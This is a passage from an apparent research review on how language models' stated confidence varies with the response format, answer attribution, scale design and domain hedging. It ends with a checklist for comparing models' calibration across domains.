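DeepSeek-R1's results on the Battery come close to such a test, because the model had to decide both whether to withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. On 37% of its right answers, R1 withdrew the answer but also bet that it was correct. R1 therefore looks extremely cautious if judged only by its withdrawals, but not if judged by its bets.

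The .00 figure concerns discrimination, so it doesn't show that models' levels of confidence are unrelated across formats. R1's conflicting responses suggest that the level can change too. Saying that a model "is cautious" is therefore too broad, but a narrower claim can still hold. For example, a model may give high numbers in medicine, law and chemistry when someone asks it for a percentage, whatever it knows. That is still a general disposition, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond when someone asks for its confidence in another way.

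Cacioli concedes that keep-or-withdraw choices may measure a model's response style as much as its self-monitoring. This is less of a defect when separating disposition from knowledge, because response style is part of what researchers want to measure. It becomes a problem when they assume that the style a model shows in one format is its style in general.

### Confidence in one's own answers

Even within one format, a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU. The study placed an answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the word "true", as a percentage,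 and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high".

Models were more confident in answers attributed to themselves than in answers attributed to the user. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for the labels. (The paper's summary gives the largest figure as "up to 26%".) GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

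The size of the effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Extra confidence in own answers, percentages | Extra confidence in own answers, labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 points | 23.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 points | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 points | 41.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 points | 19.8 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 points | 46.1 points |

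A difference in how studies ask for confidence can look like a difference in disposition. If one study asks models to rate their own answers in percentages and another presents the same answers as a user's, the gap between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B will differ by 34 points between the two studies, even though the models' knowledge is the same.

However, the models hadn't chosen their "own" answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so most of the answers it rated were wrong and many were ones it would never have chosen. The percentage prompts also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may have added to the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. That would be sensible if the model had chosen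 the answer freely, so the effect on real answers could be smaller or larger.

Attributing the answers to a user reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% for the models' own answers and from 135% to 243% for those attributed to a user.

The study also compared each model with its base version, using token probabilities for the four options. With the same plain prompt, ECE averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. The usual chat format raised the instruction-tuned models' ECE to 0.22, so most of the increase came from the training. Accuracy rose slightly at each step, so lost knowledge didn't cause the increase.

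Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that with instruction tuning, ECE in the chat format rose from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.04 to 0.14 for Qwen3 30B. Tao and colleagues, however, found that instruction tuning improved calibration in the Qwen3 family. The results may differ because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the confidence in all four options, while most studies score only the answer a model gives. Until someone applies both methods to the same replies, we can't tell from either study how instruction tuning affects confidence.

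### Rounding and the confidence scale

When models are asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use very few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on knowledge questions, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

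A favourite number can make domains look different. GPT-5.2's was 95:

| Question set | Share of answers given 95 | Accuracy of those answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 41% | 89% | 6 points |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 43% | 85% | 10 points |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 42% | 81% | 14 points |

GPT-5.2 used 95% about equally often on all three sets, so the differences in overconfidence come from differences in accuracy. This habit is general and matters to a user who sees the number, but it may be a preference for a familiar number more than a judgement about the answer. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of responses were still multiples of five, depending on the model.

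Changing the scale also changed measured discrimination. Among scales starting at 0 and ending at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, the one ending at 20 gave the highest M-ratio for every model. Llama 4 Maverick's M-ratio was 0.89 on that scale, compared with 0.82 on the usual scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, Maverick's M-ratio fell to 0.63, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

These figures may be unreliable, because Dai and Wang calculated both parts of the M-ratio from confidence and correctness, the approach that Cacioli rejected. The thresholds may also explain some of the fall. The study converted every scale to a range from 0 to 1 and counted confidence as high when it exceeded a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. On the usual scale, a response of 91 passes the lower threshold. On the scale from 60 to 100, the same response becomes (91 − 60) ÷ 40 = 0.775, and only responses of 97 or more pass. A model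 that gave the same numbers on both scales would therefore seem much less confident on the second.

ECE also fell on the 20-point scale, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2, which gives the scale's better result some independent support. But ECE is unstable when responses cluster on a few values. For GPT-5.2's MMLU answers on the usual scale, it was 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. The answers and confidence scores were identical, so changing the binning method lowered ECE by as much as the new scale appeared to.

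The choice of threshold causes similar trouble when researchers convert confidence scores into "sure" and "unsure". Cacioli tested whether models in the Atlas kept high confidence on nearly all their errors. When "sure" meant a score of 50 or more, 24 of the 33 models failed, but 28 or 29 passed when the cut-off was between 90 and 95. The wording of the prompt also mattered. In data from an earlier study of 11 models on ten benchmarks, the failure rate at a cut-off of 90 ranged from 19% to 60% across 17 ways of asking for confidence.

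### Hedging as a custom of speech

When models express doubt in words, each field's writing habits can also affect the results. Doctors often write "may" or "consult a specialist" even when they have little doubt, and a model that learned from medical text could do the same. It would then seem less confident about medicine than about history even if it was equally certain about both.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) used a design that could isolate such customs. Each prompt listed 100 probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was. The topic was a flood, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, a restaurant or the northern lights. Because the prompt supplied the probabilities,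 the model didn't need medical knowledge to choose the right phrase.

The topic affected how well most of the nine models matched phrases to numbers, but not in a consistent direction. Neither high stakes nor the number of people at risk had a systematic effect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood and hardly changed with the topic. All the models, including GPT-5.4 (0.37), did badly on the certainty of the forecast, where they mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were.

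This doesn't rule out learned politeness in medicine. The score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers within one topic. If a model described every cancer risk one step more mildly than the same flood risk, its phrases would stay in the same order and its score would barely change. Comparing the average phrase for the same numbers across topics would be a better test. The results would still be open to interpretation, because caution might lead a doctor to overstate the risk of cancer but a gambler to understate the chance of winning. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues say that separating miscalibration from socially appropriate hedging remains an open problem.

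In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of 16 models with their internal confidence on ten datasets. For each reply, they sampled 20 more and used how many supported each claim as the measure of internal confidence. A judge model rated how decisive the claim sounded. Without special instructions, the models sounded almost completely decisive even when their sampled answers disagreed. The subject of the questions had no distinct effect across models. Both findings fit a general habit of sounding sure, although none of the datasets consists of medical or legal advice, where customary hedging is most likely.

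Asking models to express doubt raised their scores by up to 0.2, and the exact wording of the request hardly mattered. But the score can rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. For decisiveness *d* and internal confidence *v*, it is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |d − v|

with equal weight on every level of *v* from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and one that always sounds half-sure scores 0.75. With the best of these simple requests, no model averaged more than 0.62. The models may therefore have gained mostly by hedging more often, and Liu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how decisive the answers sounded and how consistent they were.

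The same measurements could separate politeness from doubt. Researchers would choose medical and historical claims that a model repeats in all 20 samples, then compare how decisive the two sets sound. If the medical claims are more hedged, the likely cause is a custom of speech. The judge also needs checking, because it might score advice such as "ask your doctor" as doubt about a claim. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, which leaves room for errors that vary by domain.

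### A checklist for comparing models across domains

- Have people mark a sample of answers from every model in every domain without knowing which model wrote them. Report the scoring program's error rate for each combination, since an overall rate can hide differences between models.
- Count refusals and unreadable replies separately, and never replace a missing confidence score with a default.
- Plan the number of questions around the expected number of errors. Even if a model stays sure of every wrong answer, Cacioli's method needs 35 of them to establish that it does so more than 90% of the time.
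- Ask for confidence in at least two formats, using the same answers. One should be the format that users will see.
- Attribute the answers to the same speaker for every model, and keep the wording of the question the same.
- Look at the raw confidence values before calculating anything. Choose the cut-off and the bins in advance, then check whether another reasonable choice changes the result.
- Compare hedging between domains only on claims that the model repeats equally consistently.
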